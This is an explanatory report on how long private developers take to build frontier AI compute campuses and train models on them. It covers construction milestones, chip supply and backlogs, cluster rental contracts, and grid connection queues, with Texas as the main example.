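# How long private developers take to build frontier AI compute and train models on it

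## The stages of a frontier compute project and how each is timed

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A developer trains one on a cluster, which is a large set of accelerators networked to work on a single training run. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. The biggest clusters fill a campus, a site with several data center buildings, and such a campus can need as much electricity as a city.

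Private companies take the largest AI campuses from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the sites through satellite images and permits. Build times matter to a government, or a group of governments, planning its own project because the computing capacity of the largest single private site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, capacity would rise roughly elevenfold during a two-year wait.

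"Under two years" is a lead time, the time from committing to something (an order, a site, a training run) to having it in use. A lead time means little unless we know which events mark its start and end.

### From empty land to a released model

The work falls into nine stages: choosing a site, securing power, ordering accelerators, building, installing and commissioning the hardware, pretraining, post-training, testing, and release.

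Choosing a site gives the developer land and the right to build on it. Securing power gives the developer either a utility's promise to supply a set number of megawatts by a certain date or a power plant at the site, usually gas-fired, with the permits to run it. In practice, developers settle the two together. *Navigating the Data Center Construction Boom* (2026), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's summary of its own webinars, puts near-term power first among considerations in choosing a site. Air permits, which a site needs if its equipment produces emissions, can take months to years, according to the same summary.

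Accelerator ordering ends when the chips arrive, usually mounted in server racks. Construction produces a warm shell, which is a finished building with power and cooling, ready for the racks. During installation and commissioning, technicians place and connect the racks, then test power, cooling, servers and network together until the cluster can run real workloads.

Work on the model itself begins only then. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, turns the result into something people can use. Testing gives the developer evidence for deciding whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, has sections on model evaluations, external testing and risk assessment. At release, the model becomes available to users.

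Securing power, ordering accelerators and building can overlap almost completely once the developer has a site. Permitting can start even earlier, before the funding arrives, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Full installation has to wait for the power, the chips and the building. After that the order is fairly rigid, since a model must be trained before it can be post-trained. The main exception is that developers often bring the buildings on a campus into service one at a time, so a company can train in the first building while crews are still constructing the last.

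Not every developer goes through the whole sequence. The same Epoch AI article estimated in 2025 that renting GPUs on a modest scale involves almost no wait, buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building a very large one and a power plant to supply it takes two to three. A developer who rents still depends on all the earlier stages, which another company has already completed.

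CoreWeave, a neocloud (one of the newer companies whose business is renting out AI clusters), may have a lot of capacity partway through these stages. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists a little over 850 megawatts (MW) of active power at the end of 2025, against total contracts for about 3.1 gigawatts (GW). The contracted total is therefore much larger than the capacity customers could use at that date.

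### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other overhead. To convert IT power to facility power, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies it by the ratio of facility power to IT power at peak. By default, this ratio is 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else.

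The H100-equivalent measures a site's computing capacity rather than its electricity, as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's hardware in peak 8-bit operations per second. One H100 performs up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that speed, assuming the chip can use sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. Epoch AI halves Nvidia's figure because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity.

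Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the IT power of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW in November 2026, in eight buildings of 103 MW each.

- *From IT power to facility power.* For the first two buildings together, the data tables of Epoch AI show 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. At that ratio the whole campus comes to 824 × 1.4, or about 1,150 MW.
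- *From IT power to chips.* The next two buildings, also 206 MW, hold an estimated 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips. That works out at about 2 kilowatts of IT power per chip, which covers the chip itself plus its share of the processors, memory, storage and network around it.
- *From chips to H100-equivalents.* Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so two buildings supply roughly 255,000 H100-equivalents and eight supply 1.02 million.

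Abilene is therefore a gigawatt site in facility power but well short of a gigawatt in IT power. The two are easy to confuse because companies do not always report the same one. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that the developer Vantage reported 1.4 GW for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, a figure for IT power. Epoch AI estimates the facility power at about 2 GW, because summers there are hot and the campus uses closed-loop cooling, which is less energy-efficient than evaporating water.

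Computing capacity per megawatt also varies between sites. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than the Colossus 2 site in Memphis (1,037 MW against 946 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1.11 million). Amazon deploys its own Trainium chips, while Colossus 2's owner relies mainly on Nvidia's.

These figures are all estimates of capacity, which Epoch AI infers largely from cooling equipment and chip counts. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of the IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking lists current and projected capacity separately, and the order differs between them. New Carlisle has the most IT power in service,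 but Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has the most planned, at 2,263 MW in 2028.

The buildings on a campus may not share a network, and several users may divide them up, so a campus is not necessarily one cluster. The number of H100-equivalents at a site is the most hardware a training run there could use, and an actual run may use less.

### Where the clock starts and stops

People start the clock on a compute project at several different events and stop it at several others.

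| Event | What has happened | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Start: land purchase | The developer controls the site | The search for a site |
| Start: permit | An authority has approved construction or equipment | Buying the land and preparing the application |
| Start: land clearing | Work is visible on the ground | Most of the planning, and often the early work on power |
| Start: first rack | Servers begin to arrive | Nearly all of the construction |
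| End: handover | The tenant has a finished building | Any installation and commissioning still to come |
| End: first operational | Part of the site runs computing hardware | The rest of the campus |
| End: one gigawatt | Facility power has reached 1 GW | Any buildings beyond that point |
| End: full campus | Every planned building is in service | Training, testing and release |

With four starts and four ends, a single project can have more than a dozen durations, all of them accurate.

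The best standard definitions come from Epoch AI, which times every site by the same three milestones. Construction kickoff is the start of visible land clearing or construction, confirmed by satellite images or local permits. First operational is the first indication of live electrical load or operation. Epoch AI often infers this date by adding 150 days to the date a building's roof is complete, to allow for interior work, racks and networking. It adds more if there is still no sign of cooling and power equipment by then. The 1 GW threshold is when the facility power of the whole campus first reaches a gigawatt, even if more buildings are still to come.

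These dates are approximate because permits and satellite images show a site only at particular moments. A campus may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time the evidence shows it passing 1 GW. Epoch AI also starts timing a project only when site work begins, and the developer may already have spent a long time on land, power and permits.

Even when a standard has been set, a summary can leave the end point unclear. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), a real estate press article, reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. "Operation" there could mean the first live load or the full gigawatt. At Abilene, land clearing began at the end of May 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the first building was fully operational in late September 2025, after 16 months, and the last two at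 the start of November 2026, after 29 months. Counting from the arrival of the first racks in June 2025 to the first working building gives about three months.

Other published figures cover different stretches of the work, so it makes no sense to average them or take the median. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that land purchase to delivery can take more than four years. In *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, Lovely (2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the building shell in most US markets. Lovely separates this from "time to power", which runs from the developer's first request for a grid connection to the date the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives around two years from the start of construction to planned capacity for a campus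 like Abilene, while xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 122 days for the company's first Colossus cluster.

Companies use the same words for different milestones. Vantage's delivery date for its first building in Shackelford County is when it hands the building over to the tenant, before the data center is fully operational. When Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings to the customer, Epoch AI took this to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips there. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, and others when the computers come online. Construction contracts can also define completion misleadingly, and Lovely warns against tying it to the readiness of the building when the building may have no electricity.

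### The critical path

Because several stages overlap, adding up their durations overstates the length of a project. The critical path determines the earliest possible completion date. *Ten Best Practices*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, defines the critical path as "the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities".

In a hypothetical project, a developer settles on a site and, on the same day, orders accelerators that will take 6 months to arrive, starts a building that will take 12 months, and applies for a grid connection that will take 20. Installation needs all three, so it can't begin until month 20. Paying the supplier to deliver the chips in 3 months instead of 6 wouldn't change that date, and neither would halving the construction time.

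Schedulers use the term "float" for how long an activity can slip before it delays the finish. In this example, the chips have 14 months of float and the building has 8. The grid connection has none, so if it comes a month late, the whole project finishes a month late.

Getting power sooner shortens the project only until another stage becomes the slowest. If the developer brings in gas turbines and cuts the wait for electricity from 20 months to 10, it saves only 8 months, because the building takes 12. GAO's *Best Practice 6* tells auditors to look at near-critical paths for this reason, since they are likely to overtake the existing critical path and drive the schedule. When stages run one after another, a month saved on any of them is a month saved overall. For example, if commissioning starts in month 20 and takes 3 months, and pretraining takes 4 more, pretraining ends in month 27,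 and shortening either by a month moves that date to month 26.

Float also affects when to buy. The developer with the 20-month grid connection could order its chips in month 14 without delaying the project, though it would give up its margin for a late shipment. If it orders on the first day, expensive hardware sits in a warehouse for more than a year. Microsoft had a similar problem. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained in late 2025 that the company had chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Nadella said Microsoft lacked warm shells close to power, so faster chip deliveries would not have helped.

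## Getting accelerators: orders, backlogs and rented clusters

In late 2025 Microsoft had more chips than it could plug in, but less than a year later chips were scarce. Nvidia told investors on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, that customers' forecasts pointed to its business doubling in fiscal 2028 (roughly February 2027 to January 2028). It expected to grow by only about 70% because it could not get enough supply, and it expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that fiscal year.

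Taken at face value, those figures mean Nvidia can fill about 85% of what its customers want (1.7 ÷ 2). The real gap may be smaller, because buyers who expect a shortage tend to ask for more than they need.

A buyer's lead time, from signing an order to receiving the racks, is the time the order spends in the backlog plus the time it takes to make the hardware. A developer can avoid both by renting a finished cluster, if one is available.

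### From wafer to rack

Nvidia designs its accelerators, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on thin discs of silicon called wafers, building up the circuits in layers. Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, uses TSMC's 3-nanometer (3 nm) process. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the early 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a 3 nm wafer has about 70 layers. By a common industry rule of thumb, each layer takes 1 to 1.5 days, so a wafer takes roughly 10 to 15 weeks.

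While the wafers are being made, memory companies produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which also takes months. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. In advanced packaging, a plant then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a shared base. Manufacturers put the packaged accelerators on boards and build the boards into racks with other processors, network equipment and cooling. In Nvidia's current design, 72 accelerators in one rack work as a single unit, so the manufacturer tests the whole rack before shipping it. More faults can still appear during installation. Packaging usually adds weeks, and assembly, rack testing and shipping each take from days to a few weeks.

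Nvidia doesn't give a time for any of these steps in its quarterly commentary, but its accounts allow a rough check on the total. Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory at the end of July 2026, and the goods it sold that quarter had cost it $24.1 billion, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. At that pace the inventory would last 1.3 quarters, or about 17 weeks. TSMC reported 82 days of inventory, about 12 weeks, on its October 2026 earnings call (reproduced in Chinese in 张's *台积电法说会*). Together, these come to between six and seven months.

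Inventory figures indicate production time only roughly. TSMC's figure includes phone chips as well as accelerators, and Nvidia was stocking up to launch Vera Rubin, which combines Rubin accelerators with Vera processors. Still, the total is close to Epoch AI's estimate that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes half a year.

A buyer can wait much less time than the hardware takes to make. Nvidia commits to wafers and memory long before it knows which customer will get each rack, so hardware may already be halfway through production when a favored customer signs for it. A customer with no allocation may wait far longer than the production time.

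### The shortage in late 2026

Memory probably limits supply most in late 2026, but the evidence isn't conclusive, and companies have pointed to different shortages over the year. In January TSMC's managers said the main bottleneck for AI was their own wafer supply, not electricity, according to the summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July they said packaging capacity was still short (Statementdog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). When an analyst asked in August what the key constraint was, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, did not pick one. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying "Our entire supply chain is challenged".

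The case for memory rests on Nvidia's purchases and the prices it has paid. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, an increase it attributed mainly to memory. It also told investors that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would rise further in 2027. It forecast that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of the fiscal year.

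Prices are a poor guide to whether memory or wafers are scarcer. According to Patel, memory makers were raising their prices sharply in early 2026 while TSMC was not. TSMC rations its capacity by choosing whom to supply, so there could be a severe shortage of 3 nm wafers without a rise in their price.

According to Patel, one gigawatt of data center capacity filled with Rubin hardware takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. Phone and PC makers used to give up some of their share of chip production to AI, but Patel argues that little is left to shift, so more supply now requires new factories, which take two to three years to build.

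TSMC's schedule shows when some relief could come. The company normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nm. According to 张, the new 3 nm plants should start volume production on these dates:

- Tainan, Taiwan: first half of 2027
- Arizona, second plant: third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned
- Tainan, a further plant: first half of 2028
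- Japan, second plant: 2028

TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production, which adds capacity without a new building. But a plant that starts in the first half of 2027 can't supply many chips for racks until the second half, because its first wafers still need months of processing, packaging and assembly.

In the longer term, Patel expects the limit to be the extreme ultraviolet machines that print a chip's finest layers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. A 3 nm wafer needs about 20 passes through such a machine, and a gigawatt of Rubin hardware needs about 2 million passes once the memory and other chips are included. One machine handles around 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can make nearly 600,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of hardware therefore takes about three and a half machines a full year. ASML was making about 70 machines a year in early 2026,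 and Patel expects it to reach only a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade.

### How buyers get a place in line

Nvidia, Google and Amazon compete for the memory and TSMC wafers they need to make accelerators. Cloud companies and AI developers then compete for the finished accelerators.

At the first level, getting a place in line starts with a forecast. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the October call that the company plans capacity with its customers and their customers, and can see their product plans several years ahead. According to 张, TSMC also checks what they say by sending its own teams to see how construction and power supply are progressing at data centers in the United States. TSMC reserves equipment from its own suppliers well in advance because that equipment is also scarce.

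Suppliers give more weight to firm commitments than to forecasts. Patel says Nvidia told TSMC what it needed much earlier than Google or Amazon did, and that customers in this market sign orders they cannot cancel and sometimes pay deposits. TSMC also checked that the makers of circuit boards and memory could keep up with Nvidia before giving it the wafers. When Google asked for more capacity around the end of 2025, TSMC replied that it was sold out, that it could perhaps find 5 to 10% more for 2026, and that the real discussion was about 2027.

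TSMC considers more than who asks first or offers most when it allocates capacity. Patel says it prefers to make ordinary server processors because it regards their sales as steadier, so it is keener to supply Amazon's Graviton processor than Amazon's Trainium accelerator. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that the October call left people in the supply chain with the impression that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

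Nvidia secures its supply years in advance. Of the $279 billion it had committed by July 2026, $92 billion was due in the following six months, $87 billion in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029.

At the second level, the largest customers reserve several years of deliveries at once. In August Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would deploy an additional 2 million GPUs between that quarter and the second quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends in mid-2028. That averages 250,000 GPUs a quarter over eight quarters. A single lead time for the whole order would not be very informative, because the lead time is a few weeks for the first GPU and about two years for the last.

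The most creditworthy buyers do not have to pay in advance either. Nvidia gave certain customers with good credit ratings longer to pay for large purchases that ship over several quarters, and the average time it waits for payment rose from 45 to 60 days. Customers with weaker credit may need Nvidia's help. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations so that OpenAI can lease about 4.25 GW of capacity at a planned campus in Ohio. In return, the site will house only Nvidia hardware, with limited exceptions. The first buildings should be ready in fiscal 2029.

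Nvidia can also decide who gets scarce chips. In his interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Nvidia deliberately spreads its chips among many neoclouds so that no single customer becomes too powerful. This is an outsider's interpretation of Nvidia's motives, but if it's right, a small buyer could benefit.

SpaceX, whose xAI division built the Colossus clusters in Memphis, has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers and buys all its GPUs through individual purchase orders. It disclosed this in the filing for its share offering, which Tom's Hardware covers in *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet*. The filing's risk section also warned that SpaceX's plans depend on getting "significantly more" AI chips "than are currently available to us".

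The warning is weak evidence of a shortage at SpaceX's existing sites, because it concerns the company's plan to run AI data centers in orbit at scale, and companies selling shares must list even unlikely risks. It does show the position of a large buyer without a long-term supply contract. SpaceX hopes to make some of its own chips at a planned factory called Terafab, but warns that this may fail. TSMC has since said it is discussing whether it could use capacity there, provided TSMC runs the plant.

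### Turning a backlog into a wait

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, which ended on October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Vera Rubin brought in about $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia's supply commitments grew again, from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion in the quarter to the end of September and kept its 2026 investment budget at $60 to $64 billion.

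We can roughly estimate a waiting time, which none of these figures gives directly, by dividing the value of a seller's backlog of unfilled orders by the value of what it ships each quarter. For example, a supplier with $300 billion of unfilled orders that ships $100 billion a quarter has three quarters of work ahead of it, so a new order would arrive in about nine months.

That assumes constant shipments, orders that customers all want as soon as possible, and a seller that serves them strictly in turn. Changing any one of these changes the answer a lot:

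| Assumption | Rough wait for a new order |
|---|---|
| Constant shipments, strict order of arrival | 3 quarters |
| Shipments grow by 15% a quarter | 2.6 quarters |
| Half the backlog is for delivery more than a year away | 1.5 quarters |
| The seller puts another $100 billion of orders ahead of the new one | 4 quarters |

The AWS purchase shows why delivery dates matter. Most of its 2 million GPUs would stay in a backlog for a year or more because the agreement schedules them for later. They would delay another buyer who wants chips next quarter only if both need the same scarce parts.

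Nvidia's quarterly commentary gives no total for unfilled customer orders. The $390 billion covers Nvidia's own purchases from its suppliers, so it is not a substitute for that total. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives the company's revenue forecast for the following quarter as about $130 billion. Dividing the $390 billion by that forecast gives three quarters, but the result doesn't measure the backlog, because it compares what Nvidia pays for parts with what its customers pay for finished systems.

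At Nvidia's forecast gross margin of 71 to 72%, quarterly sales of $130 billion would cost the company about $37 billion. Dividing the $390 billion of supply commitments by that gives ten and a half quarters. This is a reasonable measure of how far ahead Nvidia has booked its supplies, but not of how long a customer waits. It fits the July schedule, under which 96% of the commitments fell due by January 2029.

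The amount of hardware a dollar buys also changes from one chip generation to the next. Nvidia estimates that it can earn about $18 billion per gigawatt of data center capacity with its older Hopper generation, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. A $40 billion order therefore covers 1.6 GW of Blackwell or 1 GW of Vera Rubin, and a backlog can grow in dollars without including more racks.

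The same estimates put Nvidia's output in the October quarter at roughly 4 GW. In that quarter, $20 billion of Vera Rubin would be about 0.5 GW, and the remaining $88 billion of data center revenue would be about 3.5 GW if it were all Blackwell. Actual output may be higher, since not every customer buys all its networking and other equipment from Nvidia. At 4 GW every 13 weeks, Nvidia ships enough hardware for a one-gigawatt campus about every three weeks, so the wait for an order of that size depends mostly on which customers Nvidia supplies first.

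### Google's and Amazon's chips

A developer can use Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips instead of waiting for Nvidia's. It will still face a shortage, because the current versions of both are made on the same 3 nm process at TSMC and also need scarce memory. In his interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel cited SemiAnalysis figures that gave Nvidia around 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027. Google was filling some of its own data centers with Nvidia GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs made.

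Anthropic still obtained about a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Dylan Patel says that Anthropic's computing team, led by people who had come from Google, saw the shortage coming before Google's managers did and negotiated the deal in time. By his account, TPU production plans then rose several times within six weeks, and Google had to explain the increase to TSMC. Google later wanted more TPUs for itself but was too late to get them for 2026. Patel admits that part of this account is "the narrative I've spun myself" from data on wafer orders and data centers, so the motives are less certain than the order of events.

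The main practical difference is how a developer gets the chips. It can buy Nvidia racks for its own building or rent them from any of dozens of cloud companies. For TPUs or Trainium, it generally has to reach an agreement with Google or Amazon, and it also has to adapt its software. Huang, whose company competes with the makers of custom chips, argued on the August call that many of these chips suit only one cloud or service and are mainly for running finished models.

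For a new customer in late 2026, TPUs or Trainium would be quicker to get only if Google or Amazon already had chips on order and was willing to part with them. The best reason for a large developer to use several kinds of chip is that a delay to one kind affects only part of its plans. Patel mentions that one of the two companies' chips was delayed by a couple of quarters.

### Renting a cluster that already exists

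Renting is the fastest way to get a working cluster, but Epoch AI's estimate of almost no wait applies only to modest amounts of compute. Nvidia said in August that its hardware was fully in use at every cloud company it supplies. Months earlier, according to Patel, Oracle and CoreWeave had already sold the new capacity they were about to switch on, and more than 98% of CoreWeave's capacity was under contracts of over three years, so little of it would come free in any given month.

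Some capacity does become available. Some older contracts run for only six months to three years, and when they expire the owner can offer the hardware to the highest bidder. Some neoclouds build before they have a customer, and some large companies rent out hardware they had meant to use themselves. A developer can also free some of its own chips for training by letting a cloud company run its models for customers on the cloud company's hardware and sharing the revenue.

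Renting at short notice is expensive. Patel saw AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s, by then an old chip, at up to $2.40 an hour. Owning and running one costs about $1.40 an hour over five years. Developers that signed five-year contracts early kept their lower prices.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the largest example of a developer renting capacity that another company had built for itself. Anthropic started using Colossus capacity in May and June 2026. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, it pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, through May 2029. SpaceX disclosed the payments in its IPO filing. Three years at the full rate come to about $45 billion. In early 2026, renting a gigawatt cost $10 to $13 billion a year, so $15 billion would have rented somewhat more than a gigawatt.

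Anthropic rented clusters that SpaceX's xAI division had already built and powered, so it did not have to wait for chips or construction. Morningstar describes the rented capacity as dormant. SpaceX competes directly with Anthropic through xAI's Grok assistant, but it evidently preferred the income to idle hardware.

Morningstar also calculates that SpaceX could recover its infrastructure spending in under a month. That can't be right if we count the chips, because the calculation uses a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, and Nvidia's estimate for Blackwell works out at about $25 million per megawatt for the company's hardware alone. SpaceX may still make a good profit, but other companies shouldn't expect to recover the cost of a cluster within weeks of renting it out.

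It is hard for a developer to plan on getting a deal like this. Anthropic could sign it only because a competitor happened to have a large working cluster that it wasn't fully using. A developer that plans to rent an existing cluster needs to know whose cluster it is and when the current user will leave.

### Renting a cluster that nobody has built

Anthropic has another contract worth $45 billion with Nscale, a British neocloud, for capacity at a data center in West Virginia. Nscale still has to raise the money and build the site. According to 정 (2026), *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, which summarizes a Financial Times report from October, Anthropic could end the contract if Nscale fails to secure construction funding or deliver the site by the deadline.

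Contracts for unbuilt capacity usually set a delivery date for each block of computing power. If the provider is late, the customer may get a discount or pay nothing until the block arrives. The contracts often also set a later deadline, after which the customer can end the contract. Since "delivery" can mean only that the building is finished, a customer that wants to train a model needs both deadlines to refer to a working cluster.

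A termination right protects the customer's money much better than its schedule. Suppose a developer signs in January 2027 for a cluster due in January 2028, with a final deadline six months after that. If the provider fails, the developer can leave in July 2028, but it has then waited 18 months and must start looking for another cluster. Earlier checkpoints, such as a date by which the provider must have its funding or grid connection, let the customer find out sooner that the provider is failing. The reported funding condition in the Nscale contract could let Anthropic leave before it had lost the whole construction period.

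These rights also make it harder for the provider to borrow. Lenders typically want a long-term commitment from a customer before they finance a data center, as Nvidia explained on its August call. Anthropic's contract should help Nscale raise money, but the commitment is worth less to a lender if Anthropic can leave when the project is late. Nvidia has started guaranteeing some neoclouds a minimum income on part of their capacity, so that they can borrow without promising the entire site to one customer. In exchange, Nvidia gets a share of revenue above that minimum.

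The provider's record matters as much as the wording. The Financial Times concluded that AI companies in a hurry for computing power had relied on some firms with little experience of building it. It adds that some industry executives expect the hundreds of neoclouds now in business to shrink to between seven and ten. Many of these companies do deliver, though. Nvidia expects its neocloud customers to finish 2026 with 8 GW of installed capacity, up from about 3 GW a year earlier.

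For scheduling, a contract like Nscale's should count as a construction project, even though the customer has signed only a rental agreement.

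## Getting power: grid connections, on-site generation and permits

Arranging electricity for a new data center often takes longer than getting the chips or constructing the building. Grid connections now take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Many developers have therefore turned to on-site generation, producing power at or beside the data center, usually from natural gas. They must still wait for equipment, an air permit and sometimes a pipeline.

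### The steps of a grid connection

Connecting a very large customer to the grid takes five steps:

1. The developer applies to the local utility, giving the location, the number of megawatts and the date it wants them.
2. Engineers at the utility and the regional grid operator study the request. They add the new customer to a computer model of the network and check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another line is out of service.
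3. The developer and the utility sign an agreement covering the upgrades the network needs, who pays for them and when power will be available. The developer usually has to put up money at this point.
4. Crews build the upgrades and a substation, which lowers the voltage of the transmission line to a level the site can use.
5. The grid operator gives permission to energize, and the site starts drawing power, often one block at a time.

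The total wait depends mostly on what the study finds. A site next to a strong line with spare capacity may need only a substation. If the region needs a new high-voltage line, finding a route, getting permits and building it can add years. The seven-to-ten-year wait therefore applies to crowded areas and isn't a national average.

The measured time to get power also depends on which step is treated as the end. The *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, separates projects with approved planning studies from those with approval to energize. It counts projects as "observed energized" only if they are fully operational. A developer could truthfully announce that its power is "approved" at either of the earlier stages, while receiving no electricity.

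### Consumers and generators wait in different queues

An interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. Power plants wait in one queue, and data centers and other large consumers wait in another. People often confuse the two, and in Texas the totals are similar. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports 438 GW of requests from large consumers in late May 2026 and 452 GW from generators.

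A data center needs its own grid connection, so a faster queue for power plants does not connect it sooner. In June 2026, for example, federal regulators accepted an expedited track at PJM, the largest US grid operator. The track is open only to a limited number of power plants that can add significant capacity quickly (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). A data center in PJM's territory may eventually benefit because the region will have more electricity to sell.

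Building next to a power plant doesn't always avoid the consumer queue either. Regulators call this co-location when the data center connects on the plant's side of its grid connection. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025), Texas's interim process for large consumers covered both co-located and stand-alone sites. A site generally has to run without the grid to avoid both queues.

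### What the Texas queue total means

By April 2026 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was assessing more than 410 GW of connection requests from large consumers, over 87% of it for data centers. The requests came to nearly five times the grid's record demand, which was 85.5 GW in August 2023, according to S&P Global.

ERCOT's large load queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. One reason is that applying was easy. According to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*, Matthew Boms, who directs a Texas energy business group, said that a company only had to fill out an information form to get in line. Speculators applied in the hope of profiting from land with a prospective power supply. Serious developers also have a reason to apply at several sites and build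 at only one.

Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the 410 GW of requests as phantom demand. That would still leave about 99 GW of credible requests, more than Texas's record peak demand. The state added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, roughly a quarter of the 99 GW. A developer with a real project may therefore face a long wait even if all the speculative requests are withdrawn.

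The number of sites already running can mislead in the other direction. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* (2026), a compilation of ERCOT's slides, lists about 9 GW approved to energize in March 2026 and 3.9 GW operating. It divides the operating figure by a queue of 439 GW to get 0.9%. This isn't a success rate, because most of the requests are too recent to have produced a working site. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that when the queue stood at just over 200 GW, most projects were aiming to start by the second quarter of 2028. Measuring the share that succeeds would require following one year's applicants until they connect or give up.

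Texas has tried to discourage speculative requests through Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law. Applicants must document that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for the grid connection study and accept terms for cutting their power use when the grid is short of power. For a one-gigawatt project, the minimum fee is $100 per megawatt, while the Nvidia hardware alone costs about $25 million per megawatt. The fee matters more to someone filing for dozens of sites, but proof of site control is probably the strongest deterrent, since a speculator would have to buy the land or an option on it.

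Knuhtsen and colleagues say speculative filings slowed after these filters were introduced, but the evidence is mixed. ERCOT reported in early March 2026 that cancellations had slightly reduced the queue, but by late May the total was higher again and nearly double its November 2025 level.

ERCOT has also changed how it studies requests. It used to study them one at a time, which works badly when many projects want the same lines, because each study depends on which earlier projects go ahead. Under rules that became final on June 18, 2026, it studies large consumers in batches and divides the available capacity among them. ERCOT (2026) says it is the first US grid operator to do this. *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (ERCOT, 2026) classifies projects that completed earlier studies and meet set criteria as "base load", separate from projects that still need capacity.

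State regulators approved ERCOT's previous formal process in May 2025, and Texas replaced it 13 months later. A project that takes three years to build could easily apply under one set of rules and connect under another.

### Federal rules for large consumers

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission and gas pipelines, to consider new rules for connecting large electricity consumers. By the following spring, FERC had already dealt with some regional cases. Its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) lists a December 2025 decision that told PJM to write clear rules for co-located consumers able to limit what they take from the grid, and the January 2026 approval of a plan for large consumers at SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States.

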